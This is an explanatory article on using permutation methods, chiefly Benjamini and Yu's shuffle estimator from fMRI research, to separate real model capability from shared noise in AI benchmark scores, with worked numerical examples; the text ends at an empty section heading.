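# Separating capability from shared noise in benchmark scores by permutation

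## Why do benchmark scores differ, and what does it mean for noise to be exchangeable?

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Each model usually gets one average score. These averages differ partly because some models are more capable and partly because of noise, such as a lucky answer, a prompt that happens to suit one model, or a grader with unusual preferences. Averaging over many questions reduces noise that affects each answer separately. It helps much less when noise affects many answers at once because they share a prompt, a random seed or a grader.

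Permutation methods are meant to measure the noise by rearranging existing scores so that the differences in capability get mixed up but the noise contributes as much as before. Whether this can work on a benchmark depends on how the noise behaves.

### The parts of a score

Suppose three models answer four questions once each, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. (A question here means any scored unit, including a long task for an AI agent.)

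| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Average | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

Model A leads by 25 points. To ask how much of that lead is real, write the score of model $m$ on question $q$ in run $r$ (one pass over all the questions) as a sum:

$$Y_{mqr} = \mu + c_m + d_q + g_{mq} + e_{mqr}$$

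The overall mean $\mu$ is about 0.58 in the table. The capability term $c_m$ is a model's expected score minus that mean. A's row average is 17 points above $\mu$, which is a noisy estimate of $c_A$. The term $d_q$ is the question's difficulty for models in general, with positive values for easy questions. Every model solved Q1, so the estimate of $d_{Q1}$ is +42 points.

The interaction $g_{mq}$ is how unusually well or badly a model does on a particular question, apart from its general level. For example, model C solved Q4, which the other models failed. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, gives two possible causes: the model has memorized that question, or the question is unusually easy for one family of models.

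The remaining term, $e_{mqr}$, is rerun noise. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a question on one run and fail it on the next. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the variance of its score (the average squared distance from the mean) is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for a question the model solves half the time and about 0.05 for one it solves 95% of the time.

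Subtracting the model's average and the question's average from C's success on Q4, then adding back the overall average, leaves a residual of $1 - 0.50 - 0.33 + 0.58 = 0.75$. This residual combines interaction and rerun noise. C may have memorized the answer (interaction) or guessed it (noise). As Stanford AIMS Lab points out, we can't tell which from one run, so separating the two requires repeated runs.

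Even repeated measurements can understate noise. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had language models grade the same answers three times to measure how much their grades varied. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were byte-identical because an intermediate service was returning stored replies. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the graders were almost perfectly consistent.

### Capability over which questions?

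The capability $c_m$ is a model's expected score over a population of questions and test conditions, so it is undefined until that population is specified. The population is often hypothetical. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen pool.

Questions don't always need to be treated as a draw from a larger pool. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving-knowledge test whose questions are public. The test only needs to show whether the learner can answer those questions, so rerun noise is the only noise. On most benchmarks, the particular questions don't matter, and a different draw from the pool would have favored different models. This variation is called question-sampling noise.

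The choice of population moves a fixed quantity from one side of the ledger to the other. Average a model's scores over $n$ questions and $R$ runs:

$$\bar Y_m = \mu + c_m + \bar d + \bar g_m + \bar e_m$$

The average interaction $\bar g_m$ is part of the model's capability if only these questions matter, but it is noise if they stand in for a wider pool. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, the interaction has variance 0.06, rerun noise has variance 0.14, and both vary independently from question to question. If we ignore the difficulty that all models share, the noise in a model's average after one run has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.14/100}$, or 3.7 points, for the fixed questions and $\sqrt{0.20/100}$, or 4.5 points, for the pool. After ten runs, these fall to 1.2 and 2.7 points. More runs would push the first figure toward zero, but the second never falls below 2.4 points because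 rerunning a model does not draw new questions.

This distinction can change whether two models are judged to differ. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, separates "benchmark accuracy" on the questions at hand from "generalized accuracy" over the universe of similar questions. NIST found that some pairs of models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and both results are correct because they concern different quantities.

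Test conditions work the same way. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, define a model's true performance on a question as its expected score over all natural rewordings. They gave seven small open models eight tasks, in the original wording and in many variants. In 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, the original wording gave a systematically different score, by up to 15 percentage points. The direction varied. On a task about rhyming words, the original wording lowered one model's score and raised the scores of two others. A gain or loss that one model gets from a test condition, beyond the condition's average effect, is a model-by-condition effect. Someone who will only ever use the original wording can count this effect as capability, but it is noise for anyone else.

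| Population behind "capability" | Part of capability, besides $c_m$ | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| These questions, this prompt | average interaction, model-by-prompt effect | rerun noise |
| All similar questions, this prompt | model-by-prompt effect | average interaction, rerun noise |
| All similar questions, all reasonable prompts | nothing | average interaction, model-by-prompt effect, rerun noise |

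Rerunning a test under one prompt therefore gives no information about other prompts. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' writing, likewise says that agreement between a grader's reruns generalizes only to the same prompt and grading model.

Anand shows how much the choice of population can matter. MT-Bench is a set of open-ended questions whose answers a language model grades. With a single grader and an unlimited number of questions, real differences between systems would account for a share of 0.600 of the variance in average scores if the grader could be any of a panel of nine, and 0.798 if it could only be one of the six current-generation graders. So a reliability figure without a stated population is not very informative.

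"Capability" here means a model's expected score on more questions of the same kind, which can be stable and still mislead. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, from the same textbook, describes a coding benchmark whose questions came from a popular tutorial site. Models that trained on the site consistently rank highest. Their memorized solutions count as capability over that population of questions, so permuting the scores cannot reveal that the population was a poor choice.

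### When shared difficulty cancels

Some shared effects do no harm to a comparison. Subtract model B's average from model A's:

$$\bar Y_A - \bar Y_B = (c_A - c_B) + (\bar g_A - \bar g_B) + (\bar e_A - \bar e_B)$$

The mean $\mu$ and the average difficulty $\bar d$ cancel because both models answered the same questions. If ambiguous wording lowers every model's score by 10 points on one question out of four, every average falls by 2.5 points and the gaps between models don't change. The same holds for the between-model variance, which is the sample variance of the models' averages (0.021 in the small table). Its expected value is the variance of true capability across models plus a noise level, and neither depends on common difficulty.

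For this reason, generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, distinguishes two kinds of error. Relative error changes the ranking, while absolute error also includes anything that raises or lowers all the scores together. A hard set of questions that lowers every model's score by the same amount makes the claim that a model "solves 58% of problems of this kind" inaccurate, but doesn't change the ranking.

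How much pairing helps depends on how far models agree about which questions are hard. For two models on the same questions, the variance of the difference in their scores is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

Covariance measures how two quantities vary together. It is the average product of their deviations from their means, and correlation is covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Miller takes two models whose expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, with a correlation of 0.5. Each variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so comparing the models on the same questions cuts the per-question variance of the score difference from 1/6 to 1/12. (Miller prints 1/9, but the formula gives 1/12.) If the correlation were 1, this variance would be zero. The remaining variance comes from interaction between model and question,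 meaning that the gap between the models' expected scores changes from one question to the next.

The cancellation needs a complete table, in which every model answers every question. Wang compares a student who scores 50% on this year's exam with one who scores 60% on last year's, which may have been easier. In the small table, if we score model A only on Q3 and Q4, it gets 0.50, and if we score model B only on Q1 and Q2, it gets 1.00. B then leads by 50 points, although A did at least as well as B on every question.

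Public collections of scores often have gaps of this sort. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) assembles a table of models' scores on whole benchmarks and warns that the entries come from sources with different prompts, sampling settings and harnesses (the software that runs the test). A difference in harness alone can shift a score by more than 5 points.

The effects also have to add, which they cannot always do on a scale that stops at 0 and 1. The Rasch model, a standard formula from educational testing, adds ability and difficulty on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of success. On a question of difficulty 0, two models with abilities 1 and 0 succeed 73% and 50% of the time, a gap of 23 points. If the question becomes 3 units easier for both, they succeed 98% and 95% of the time, and the gap shrinks to 3 points. Any scores can still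 be split into the same terms as before, but part of the shared difficulty now appears as interaction. This is most likely on benchmarks that are nearly solved or nearly impossible.

### Exchangeable noise and its weaker relatives

Noise that differs between models does not cancel, and how much of it survives averaging depends on covariance. If $n$ residuals have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their average has variance

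$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

With 100 questions and a correlation of only 0.05 between residuals, the variance is almost six times what it would be if the residuals were independent. An analyst who treats shared noise as independent will mistake much of it for capability.

Permutation methods avoid estimating each correlation by relying on symmetry, meaning that reordering the data leaves the distribution of the noise unchanged. This assumption has weaker and stronger versions, which differ in how much symmetry they require.

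The strongest common assumption is that the noise terms are independent and identically distributed. They all come from the same distribution, and knowing one does not help predict another. Reordering them therefore leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

Quantities are exchangeable when reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, stress that this allows dependence, as long as the dependence is the same throughout. Normally distributed noise is exchangeable when all terms have the same variance and all pairs have the same covariance. A shock that adds the same amount to every term makes the terms strongly dependent but leaves them exchangeable.

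Scores from reruns with fresh random seeds are exchangeable. If a model answers one question five times and scores 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, any other order of three successes and two failures was just as likely, because the run numbers carry no information. The scores are still dependent for someone who doesn't know how hard the question is. If every success probability from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand, four successes in four runs raise the chance of success on the fifth from 1/2 to 5/6, whatever order the runs are in.

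Questions about two reading passages are not exchangeable. Suppose Q1 to Q3 concern one text and Q4 to Q6 another, and a model that misreads a text tends to lose points on all three of its questions. Suppose also that the residuals have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.4 within a passage and none across passages. Swapping Q3 with Q4 changes the joint distribution, because the residuals in positions 1 and 3 were correlated before the swap and are uncorrelated after it. Reordering questions within a passage, or exchanging one whole passage for the other, leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Winkler and colleagues call such groups exchangeability blocks. An analyst who ignores the blocks and assumes independence will underestimate the variance of the average of the six residuals, getting 0.17 instead of 0.30.

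If we assume that the names of the models and the numbers of the questions carry no information, we can swap whole rows or whole columns of a score table without changing the table's distribution. We still cannot swap single cells freely, because scores in the same row share a model and scores in the same column share a question. *Empirical Process Results for Exchangeable Arrays* (Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch, 2019) studies data of this kind, with trade between countries as its main example. Exports from one country to another depend on something about each country and something about the pair. Similarly, a score depends on the model, the question and something specific to that cell, and the additive score model is the special case in which these three effects add up.

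A still weaker condition requires only that variances and covariances, rather than the whole joint distribution, stay the same under one particular permutation. For example, suppose measurements are taken at regular intervals, and the covariance between any two depends only on how far apart they are. The measurements are not exchangeable, because neighbors are more alike than distant pairs. But reversing the whole sequence doesn't change the variances and covariances, because every pair stays the same distance apart. Swapping just two measurements generally does change some covariances.

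The condition restricts only variances and covariances, not the rest of the distribution. Suppose one noise term is −1 or 1 with equal probability and another is normally distributed with variance 1. If they are uncorrelated, swapping them preserves every variance and covariance but changes their joint distribution. That change would be a problem for an exact significance test, which uses the whole distribution, but not for estimating how much variance the noise contributes.

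Benjamini and Yu (2013), in *The shuffle estimator for explainable variance in fMRI experiments*, use reversal in this way to separate signal from noise in brain scans. They require only that the permutation be noise-conserving, meaning that it leaves the noise's expected contribution to the variance of the averages unchanged. This is a weaker condition than an unchanged covariance, because individual covariances can change as long as their total contribution stays the same.

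This requirement is modest, so it may be practical for benchmarks, where nobody knows the full pattern of shared noise. But the noise also has to behave differently from capability when the scores are rearranged. Questions about the same passage produce a visible cluster of scores that rise and fall together. A prompt that suits model A, however, may raise all of A's scores by the same amount, just as greater capability would. Which kinds of shared noise can be distinguished from capability by rearranging a single table of scores?

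## How can shuffling measure noise without a model of the noise?

Benjamini and Yu developed the shuffle estimator for an experiment in which one person viewed 120 photographs, 13 times each, during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI tracks the flow of oxygenated blood and gives a separate series of measurements for each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. Each voxel had 1,560 measurements, one per viewing. Benjamini and Yu wanted to know how much of the variation in measurements between photographs was a response to the photographs and how much was noise. A photograph corresponds to a model on a benchmark, and its 13 measurements correspond to the model's scores.

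The noise in such data is correlated, partly because blood flow changes slowly. Describing it fully would take a correlation for every pair of measurements, or over 1.2 million numbers for a series of 1,560 measurements. Statisticians usually assume a formula for how the correlation fades with time instead, but then the answer depends on the formula. The shuffle estimator needs no such formula, because Benjamini and Yu treat everything the noise adds to the variance of the averages as a single unknown number.

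### One equation, two unknowns

Write the measurement at time $t$ as

$$Y_t = A_{h(t)} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $h(t)$ is the image on display at that time, $A$ is the voxel's typical response to that image, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. The images are random draws from a large pool, so their effects are independent and have a common variance $\sigma_A^2$, the signal variance. The noise is independent of these effects, but the noise terms can be correlated with each other.

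Now average the $n$ measurements of each of the $m$ images. The average for image $j$ is $\bar Y_j = A_j + \bar\varepsilon_j$, and the sample variance of these averages is the between-image variance:

$$V = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\bar Y_j - \bar Y)^2$$

Expanding the square gives a signal part, a noise part and a cross product of the two. The cross product is zero on average because signal and noise are independent. This leaves

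$$E[V] = \sigma_A^2 + N$$

where $N$ is the noise level. We can compute $V$ from the data, but one equation can't give us both $\sigma_A^2$ and $N$.

Ordinary analysis of variance gets a second equation from the repeats. It takes the variance among repeats of the same image, divides by $n$ to get the noise in an average, and subtracts this from $V$. This method is still common. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (Khosla and Wehbe, 2026) estimates noise from the variance across three responses to each image, subtracts it from the variance of the responses, and describes this as the standard procedure.

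The subtraction is correct if the repeats have independent noise. If they share noise, they agree with each other more than they should, and the noise looks smaller than it is. Suppose every noise term has variance $\sigma^2$. Let $r_w$ be the average noise correlation between two measurements of the same image, and $r_b$ the average between measurements of different images. Then

$$N = \sigma^2\left[\frac{1+(n-1)r_w}{n} - r_b\right]$$

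whereas analysis of variance estimates it, on average, as $\sigma^2(1-r_w)/n$. The difference is $\sigma^2(r_w - r_b)$, and all of it ends up in the signal. The number of repeats has dropped out of this expression, so repeating each image more often does not help unless it also lowers the correlations. A disturbance that affects all the measurements equally does no harm, because then $r_w = r_b$.

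In a small example, three images appear in the order A A B C B C. The signal variance and the noise variance are both 1, and the noise has a correlation of 0.6 between neighboring measurements, 0.3 between measurements two steps apart, and zero beyond that. The repeats of A are one step apart and those of B and C are two steps apart, so the average noise correlation between repeats is $r_w = 0.4$. Between different images, the average is $r_b = 0.25$. The true noise level is 0.45, but analysis of variance estimates it as 0.30 on average, and therefore estimates the signal variance as 1.15 instead of 1.

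Dependent repeats can cause much larger errors than this. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives an example in which two rats are each measured ten times to test whether they come from a population with a mean of 50. The 95% confidence interval is 32.9 to 40.2 if the 20 measurements are treated as independent, but −46.3 to 119.4 if the two rats are treated as the sample.

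Brain researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by comparing responses across separate scanner runs. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019) estimate noise this way in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, and warn that ignoring variation between runs makes the responses look more predictable than they are. But the comparison requires each image to appear in several runs. In Benjamini and Yu's data, all 13 showings of a given photograph took place in just one of the ten sessions.

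### A second equation from the same data

Benjamini and Yu get their second equation by rearranging the measurements and keeping the image labels where they were. In the miniature experiment, suppose the six measurements are 5, 4, 2, 3, 1 and 3, and reverse them:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image label | A | A | B | C | B | C |
| Original measurement | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
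| Reversed measurement | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Image that produced it | C | B | C | B | A | A |

The group labeled A now contains one response to C and one to B. The group labeled B contains one to C and one to A, and the group labeled C contains one to B and one to A. Each new average mixes responses to two images, so the averages differ less than before.

The signal in the first group is now $(A_B + A_C)/2$. Its deviation from the mean of the three effects is half of image A's deviation, with the sign reversed. The deviations in the other two groups are halved in the same way, so the signal contributes a quarter as much to the variance as before.

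However, the noise contributes as much as before, whatever its correlations are, as long as they depend only on the distance in time. In the original order, the measurements averaged together are 1, 2 and 2 steps apart. After the reversal, the groups contain the measurements from times 6 and 5, 4 and 2, and 3 and 1, which are again 1, 2 and 2 steps apart.

Let $V^*$ be the between-group variance of the rearranged data. The two equations are

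$$E[V] = \sigma_A^2 + N$$
$$E[V^*] = a\,\sigma_A^2 + N$$

where $a$, the mixing constant, is the fraction of signal variance that survives the permutation. It is 1/4 here. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes $N$, and dividing by $1-a$ gives the shuffle estimator:

$$\hat\sigma_A^2 = \frac{V - V^*}{1-a}$$

The original averages are 4.5, 1.5 and 3, with a variance of 2.25. The rearranged averages are 2, 3.5 and 3.5, with a variance of 0.75. The estimated signal variance is therefore $(2.25-0.75)/0.75 = 2$, leaving 0.25 for the noise level. Six measurements are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the method is right on average. With the correlations assumed earlier, the expected values of $V$ and $V^*$ are 1.45 and 0.70, and their difference divided by 0.75 is 1, the true signal variance.

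In general, let $w_{jk}$ be the fraction of the measurements in group $j$ that come from image $k$ after the rearrangement. The signal in that group's average has variance $\sigma_A^2\sum_k w_{jk}^2$, while the overall mean does not change. Working through the sample variance gives

$$a = \frac{1}{m-1}\left(\sum_{j}\sum_{k} w_{jk}^2 - 1\right)$$

Benjamini and Yu write the same quantity with matrices. In the example, six of the fractions are 1/2 and the rest are 0, so $a = (1.5-1)/2 = 1/4$. The value of $a$ would be 0 if every group had an equal share of every image, and 1 if every group still came from a single image. Because $a$ depends only on the order of the images and the permutation, a researcher can calculate it before collecting any data.

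A small $a$ is better because dividing by $1-a$ magnifies errors. Benjamini's software manual, *The Shuffle Estimator for Explainable Variance* (2016), calls $1/(1-a)$ the normalizer and recommends keeping it close to 1. It is 1.33 for the reversal above, but it would be 10 if $a$ were 0.9. The division also magnifies any mistake about the noise. If a permutation changes the noise level from $N$ to $N^*$, the estimated signal variance is off by

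$$\frac{N-N^*}{1-a}$$

on average. So a permutation that breaks up shared noise makes the signal look too large.

### Which permutations conserve the noise?

A permutation can change only which measurements are in the same group. It doesn't change the overall mean, the individual noise variances or the complete set of pairs of measurements. So when every image has the same number of repeats, a permutation is noise-conserving exactly when the average noise covariance between measurements in the same group stays the same.

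We can't check this condition from the covariances because they are unknown. Benjamini and Yu instead look at how the data were collected for a reason to think that two arrangements have equal noise. They name three kinds of symmetry.

**Uncorrelated noise.** If no two noise terms are correlated, a permutation has no covariances to change, so it conserves the noise. The same is true when every pair has the same covariance. But this assumption takes us back to analysis of variance, because averaging $V^*$ and $a$ over all possible permutations and putting the averages into the shuffle formula gives exactly the ordinary estimate. In the miniature experiment, a random permutation has an average $a$ of 0.4 and lowers the noise level from 0.45 to 0.36 on average. The formula then gives 1.15, the same overestimate as before, so shuffling at random does not protect against shared noise.

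In a stationary time series, the covariance depends only on distance in time, so reversal conserves the noise. The correlation can fade, oscillate or jump from one distance to the next, and it doesn't have to be estimated, but it must follow the same pattern throughout the series. If the noise in neighboring measurements became more strongly correlated late in the experiment, reversal could move that correlation into or out of the groups.

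Sometimes permutations other than reversal also work. In the miniature experiment, we could also group the measurements from times 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and 5 and 6. The distances within the groups are again 2, 2 and 1, and each group again mixes two images, although this permutation changes many distances between measurements in different groups. When several noise-conserving permutations have similar values of $a$, Benjamini and Yu suggest averaging their estimates to reduce the error.

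Moving every measurement one place earlier, and the first one to the end, is riskier. Most distances between measurements stay the same, but the first measurement is now grouped with one from four steps away. In the miniature experiment, this lowers the noise level to 0.375 and makes the estimate too high by 0.15. In a long series, moving the first measurement to the end affects only a few pairs. Benjamini also warns that a shift moves measurements from one session into another, where the assumptions may not hold.

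**Independent blocks.** Suppose measurements come in sessions, with noise that is independent between sessions and equally correlated for every pair within a session. These sessions are exchangeability blocks, like the two reading passages, so we can reorder measurements within a session, or swap whole sessions that have the same length, noise variance and noise correlation. If a miscalibrated scanner raises every reading in one session by the same amount, it raises the average of every group in that session by that amount, both before and after reordering.

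These symmetries can be combined. For the photographs, Benjamini and Yu assumed that the noise was stationary within each session and independent between sessions, and they reversed the whole series. The sessions were equally long, so this also reversed the order within each one. It gave $a = 0.14$. No permutation that kept the sessions together could have brought $a$ below 0.076, because each session had its own 12 photographs and the differences between the sessions' average photographs would always remain.

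### Permutations that do nothing

Some permutations conserve the noise whatever its correlations are, but are useless. Exchanging the two measurements of image A leaves the averages unchanged, and exchanging all of A's measurements with all of B's only swaps their averages. In both cases the variance stays the same, so $a = 1$, the second equation repeats the first, and the formula would divide zero by zero. Benjamini and Yu call these permutations trivial and prove that $a$ is below 1 for all others.

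Whether a permutation is trivial depends on the order of the images. Reversal works for A A B C B C, but it is trivial for A B C C B A because it keeps each image's two measurements grouped together. It is also trivial for A B C A B C, where it only swaps the labels of A and C. Benjamini and Yu attribute the low $a$ in the scanner data to an irregular, pseudo-random order, and recommend planning an experiment so that the intended permutation mixes the images well.

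Shuffling can't separate signal from shared noise if each image is measured in its own session and the scanner's calibration shifts all the readings in that session. The only permutations that keep sessions together reorder one image's measurements or exchange whole images. These are trivial because they leave the same measurements grouped together. The calibration error and the response to the image are the same for every repeat, so nothing in the data distinguishes them. Shuffling measurements across sessions would scatter the shared error, lower the noise estimate and count the error as signal.

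### The signal share as a ceiling on prediction

Neuroscientists usually want to know the signal share, which Benjamini and Yu call explainable variance. It is the signal variance divided by the expected between-image variance:

$$\omega^2 = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2+N}, \qquad \hat\omega^2 = \frac{1}{1-a}\left(1-\frac{V^*}{V}\right)$$

With the assumed variances in the miniature experiment, the true share is $1/1.45$, or 0.69. The six measurements in the table give an estimate of 0.89.

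The signal share limits how well any model of the brain can predict the average responses. Even a model that knew the voxel's true response to every image would not match the measured averages exactly, because they contain noise. Benjamini and Yu prove that the expected squared correlation between such a model's predictions and the averages is approximately $\omega^2$, with a bias smaller than $1/(m-1)$, or less than 0.01 for 120 images. So if a real model reaches a squared correlation of 0.65 on a voxel whose signal share is 0.69, most of its remaining error is noise, and the best way to improve the result is to collect cleaner data. If it reaches 0.20, there is room for a better model. Researchers can make this judgment without first having a good model.

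Lage-Castellanos and colleagues show that the ceiling on an ordinary correlation is the square root of the ratio of signal variance to total variance. If signal makes up 0.69 of the total variance, the ceiling is 0.83. Someone who left out the square root would use 0.69 instead, and a model with a correlation of 0.75 would seem to exceed the ceiling when it is below the correct one. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) report in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* that researchers often make this mistake.

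The share also depends on how many repeats are averaged. If the signal variance is 1 and each measurement has independent noise of variance 1, the share rises from 0.67 with two repeats to 0.91 with ten, though the voxel is no more responsive to images. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues also define their ceiling for a model with unlimited training data, so a real model may fall short of it just because it had too few examples to learn from.

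*Compute the explainable variance*, a tutorial from the Gallant Lab, which collected the scanner data, defines signal as the part of the response that stays the same when an image is repeated. This includes more than the brain's processing of the image. Maier and colleagues note that if certain images reliably change a person's heart rate or gaze, the resulting changes in the scan are reproducible and count as signal. The shuffle estimator can't remove effects tied to the image in this way, just as it can't remove a calibration error that affects only one image.

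### What Benjamini and Yu prove

Benjamini and Yu prove that the estimator of the signal variance is unbiased if the additive model holds and the permutation is nontrivial and noise-conserving. This means the estimates would average out to the true value over many repetitions of the experiment. The proof doesn't require the signal or the noise to be normally distributed. A single estimate can still be far off, or even negative. If the six measurements in the table had arrived in the opposite order, $V$ and $V^*$ would have swapped values and the estimate would have been −2.

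A variance can't be negative, so Benjamini and Yu recommend replacing negative estimates with zero, but this introduces an upward bias. If a voxel doesn't respond to the images at all, and its noise is stationary and normally distributed, any series of measurements is as likely as its reversal. Positive and negative estimates of the same size are then equally likely, so they average to zero. Replacing the negative ones with zero makes the average positive. Maier and colleagues find the same bias in other estimators that cut off at zero, mostly for weak signals and short recordings. Keeping the negative values avoids this bias when averaging over many voxels. By default, Benjamini's software replaces them with −0.00001, but it has an option to keep them.

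The signal share is biased even without the cutoff, because it is a ratio of two uncertain quantities. Suppose one experiment gives a signal variance of 0 and a between-image variance of 1, and another gives 2 and 3. The two shares are 0 and 0.67, which average 0.33. But the average signal variance divided by the average between-image variance is 0.5. Benjamini and Yu found in their simulations that the bias was negligible compared with the scatter of the estimates.

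Benjamini and Yu prove that the estimates converge to the true values (consistency) when the number of images grows without limit and the dependence in the noise decays. Repeating the same few images more times is not enough, because the variance of the images' effects is hard to estimate from a handful of images. For normally distributed data, they express the condition on dependence through the eigenvalues of the noise correlation matrix, which measure how much of the noise lies in separate shared patterns. The sum of the squares of the $m-1$ largest eigenvalues, divided by $n^2(m-1)^2$, must shrink toward zero.

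Suppose the scanner data come from $S$ equally long sessions, with a noise correlation of $\rho$ within each session and none between them. As the number of images grows, the expression approaches $\rho^2/S$, so it goes to zero only if the number of sessions grows too. With ten sessions, the signal variance may still converge as images are added, because shuffling within sessions cancels their shared errors exactly. But those errors remain in $V$, the denominator of the signal share, and across only ten sessions they may happen to be unusually large or small.

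Benjamini and Yu have no general formula for the estimator's variance, so an estimate does not come with an error bar. They also have no rule for choosing the best permutation, and different choices can give different answers on the same data. They recommend choosing one before the analysis, based on the expected structure of the noise and the value of $a$, so that researchers can't pick the permutation that gives the result they want.

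## How well did the method work on simulated data and brain scans?

Because there is no formula for the estimator's error, Benjamini and Yu measured the error on simulated data, where they had set the true signal variance themselves. The true signal variance in the brain scans is unknown, so they compared those estimates with how well an existing model predicted each voxel.

### Simulated data

Each artificial dataset had 120 images with 15 repeats. Benjamini and Yu varied the signal variance from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They generated 1,000 datasets at each setting, once with block noise and once with time-series noise.

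In the block simulations, all measurements in a session shared one random error with variance 0.5, and each also had an independent error with variance 0.7. All 15 repeats of an image fell in the same session, so analysis of variance would not detect the shared error. It would estimate the noise level as 0.7/15, or about 0.05, when the true level is about 0.53. Even with no signal, it would estimate a signal variance of about 0.48 on average. With measurements shuffled at random within each session, the shuffle estimator was right on average at every setting.

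The published description of these sessions must contain an error. It lists 20 sessions of five images, which makes 100 images instead of 120, and gives a mixing constant $a$ of 0.115. But with 20 equal sessions, no permutation that keeps the sessions together can bring $a$ below 19/119, or about 0.16. The error is probably only in the description, because using a value of $a$ that low would have made the estimates about 10% too low.

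In the time-series simulations, the noise correlation fell gradually, from about 0.68 between neighboring measurements to 0.01 between measurements 125 steps apart. The images came in random order, and reversing the series gave $a = 0.064$. The estimates were again right on average, but analysis of variance would have been nearly unbiased too. In a random order, repeats of one image are typically no closer together than measurements of different images, so the average noise correlations $r_w$ and $r_b$ are almost equal. The block simulations are therefore better evidence that shuffling can handle shared noise.

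Benjamini and Yu also used the time-series noise to compare their estimator with restricted maximum likelihood (REML). REML starts from a formula for the noise correlations and finds the variances and correlation parameters that best fit the data, after setting aside the overall mean. REML was given the correct formula, while the shuffle estimator relied only on the noise being stationary. At signal variances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the REML estimates were too low on average and slightly more spread out than the shuffle estimates. With no signal, REML did better, probably because it can't return a negative variance, so its estimates bunch near zero while shuffle estimates scatter on both sides.

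REML's estimates were too low, which is odd because a likelihood method with the right formula normally uses large samples very efficiently. In 0.5% to 1% of the runs, REML put the signal variance at practically zero, and Benjamini and Yu suspect that the numerical search failed. But failures this rare would lower the average by only about 1%. The comparison shows that shuffling can compete with a correct noise model, but it is weak evidence that shuffling is better in general, because it covers only one noise pattern and one software package.

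### Brain scans

The scans came from Jack Gallant's laboratory at Berkeley, where researchers had fitted a predictive model to each voxel using responses to 1,750 other photographs. Each model predicted the voxel's response to a photograph as a weighted sum of 10,409 features, which measured edges at different positions, sizes and orientations. The researchers then tested the models on the 120 repeated photographs. A voxel's prediction accuracy is the squared correlation between the predicted responses and the measured averages.

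Benjamini and Yu used the 1,250 voxels in the primary visual cortex (V1), where accuracy ranged from near zero to high. Measurements were strongly correlated only within a session. This pattern didn't follow the order of the photographs, so it was probably mostly noise, which is why they reversed the series.

The estimated signal share followed prediction accuracy closely, with a correlation of about 0.9. The best-fitting line was

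$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.66\,\hat\omega^2 - 0.009$$

so a voxel with a signal share of 0.6 would typically have an accuracy of about 0.39. Taken at face value, the model captured roughly two-thirds of what was predictable. Almost all the voxels with an accuracy below 0.05 had low signal shares, and the shuffle estimator had picked them out without any information about what the photographs showed.

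The other methods did much worse. Because repeats shared their session's noise, analysis of variance gave signal shares as high as 0.8 to voxels that the model could hardly predict. REML with an exponentially fading correlation also overestimated the signal, and its estimates were erratic. A more flexible version, in which each noise term depends on the previous three, gave very different shares to voxels with the same accuracy. REML had the right formula for the noise in the simulations, but nobody knows the right formula for real scans.

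### How much the agreement proves

Prediction accuracy is an indirect check, because it also depends on the model. If the model captures a fraction $f$ of a voxel's signal variance, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx f\,\omega^2$$

Accuracy can therefore stand in for the signal share only if $f$ is about the same for every voxel. Benjamini and Yu argue that this assumption is reasonable in V1, whose parts have similar functions, so one set of features should suit them all about equally well. The assumption would be poor for a more varied region. Suppose two voxels both have a signal share of 0.6, and the model captures 80% of the signal in one and 10% in the other. Their accuracies would be 0.48 and 0.06, so even a perfect estimate of the signal share would look wrong when judged against accuracy.

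Even if $f$ is constant, a high correlation shows only that the estimates rank the voxels well. If every estimated share were 20% too high, the correlation would still be 0.9, but a true slope of 0.79 would appear as 0.66. So we can't tell from the slope whether the model misses a third of the signal or the estimates are somewhat inflated. The intercept does suggest that the estimates don't all include some fixed amount of shared noise. If they did, voxels that the model can't predict would have estimated shares well above zero, but the fitted line gives them a share of about 0.01.

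The two measures are not fully independent, because both come from the same scans and divide by the between-image variance. A burst of noise that inflates this variance therefore lowers both. The voxels also all come from one person and the same ten sessions, so they amount to far fewer than 1,250 separate tests.

### Permutations that nearly conserve the noise

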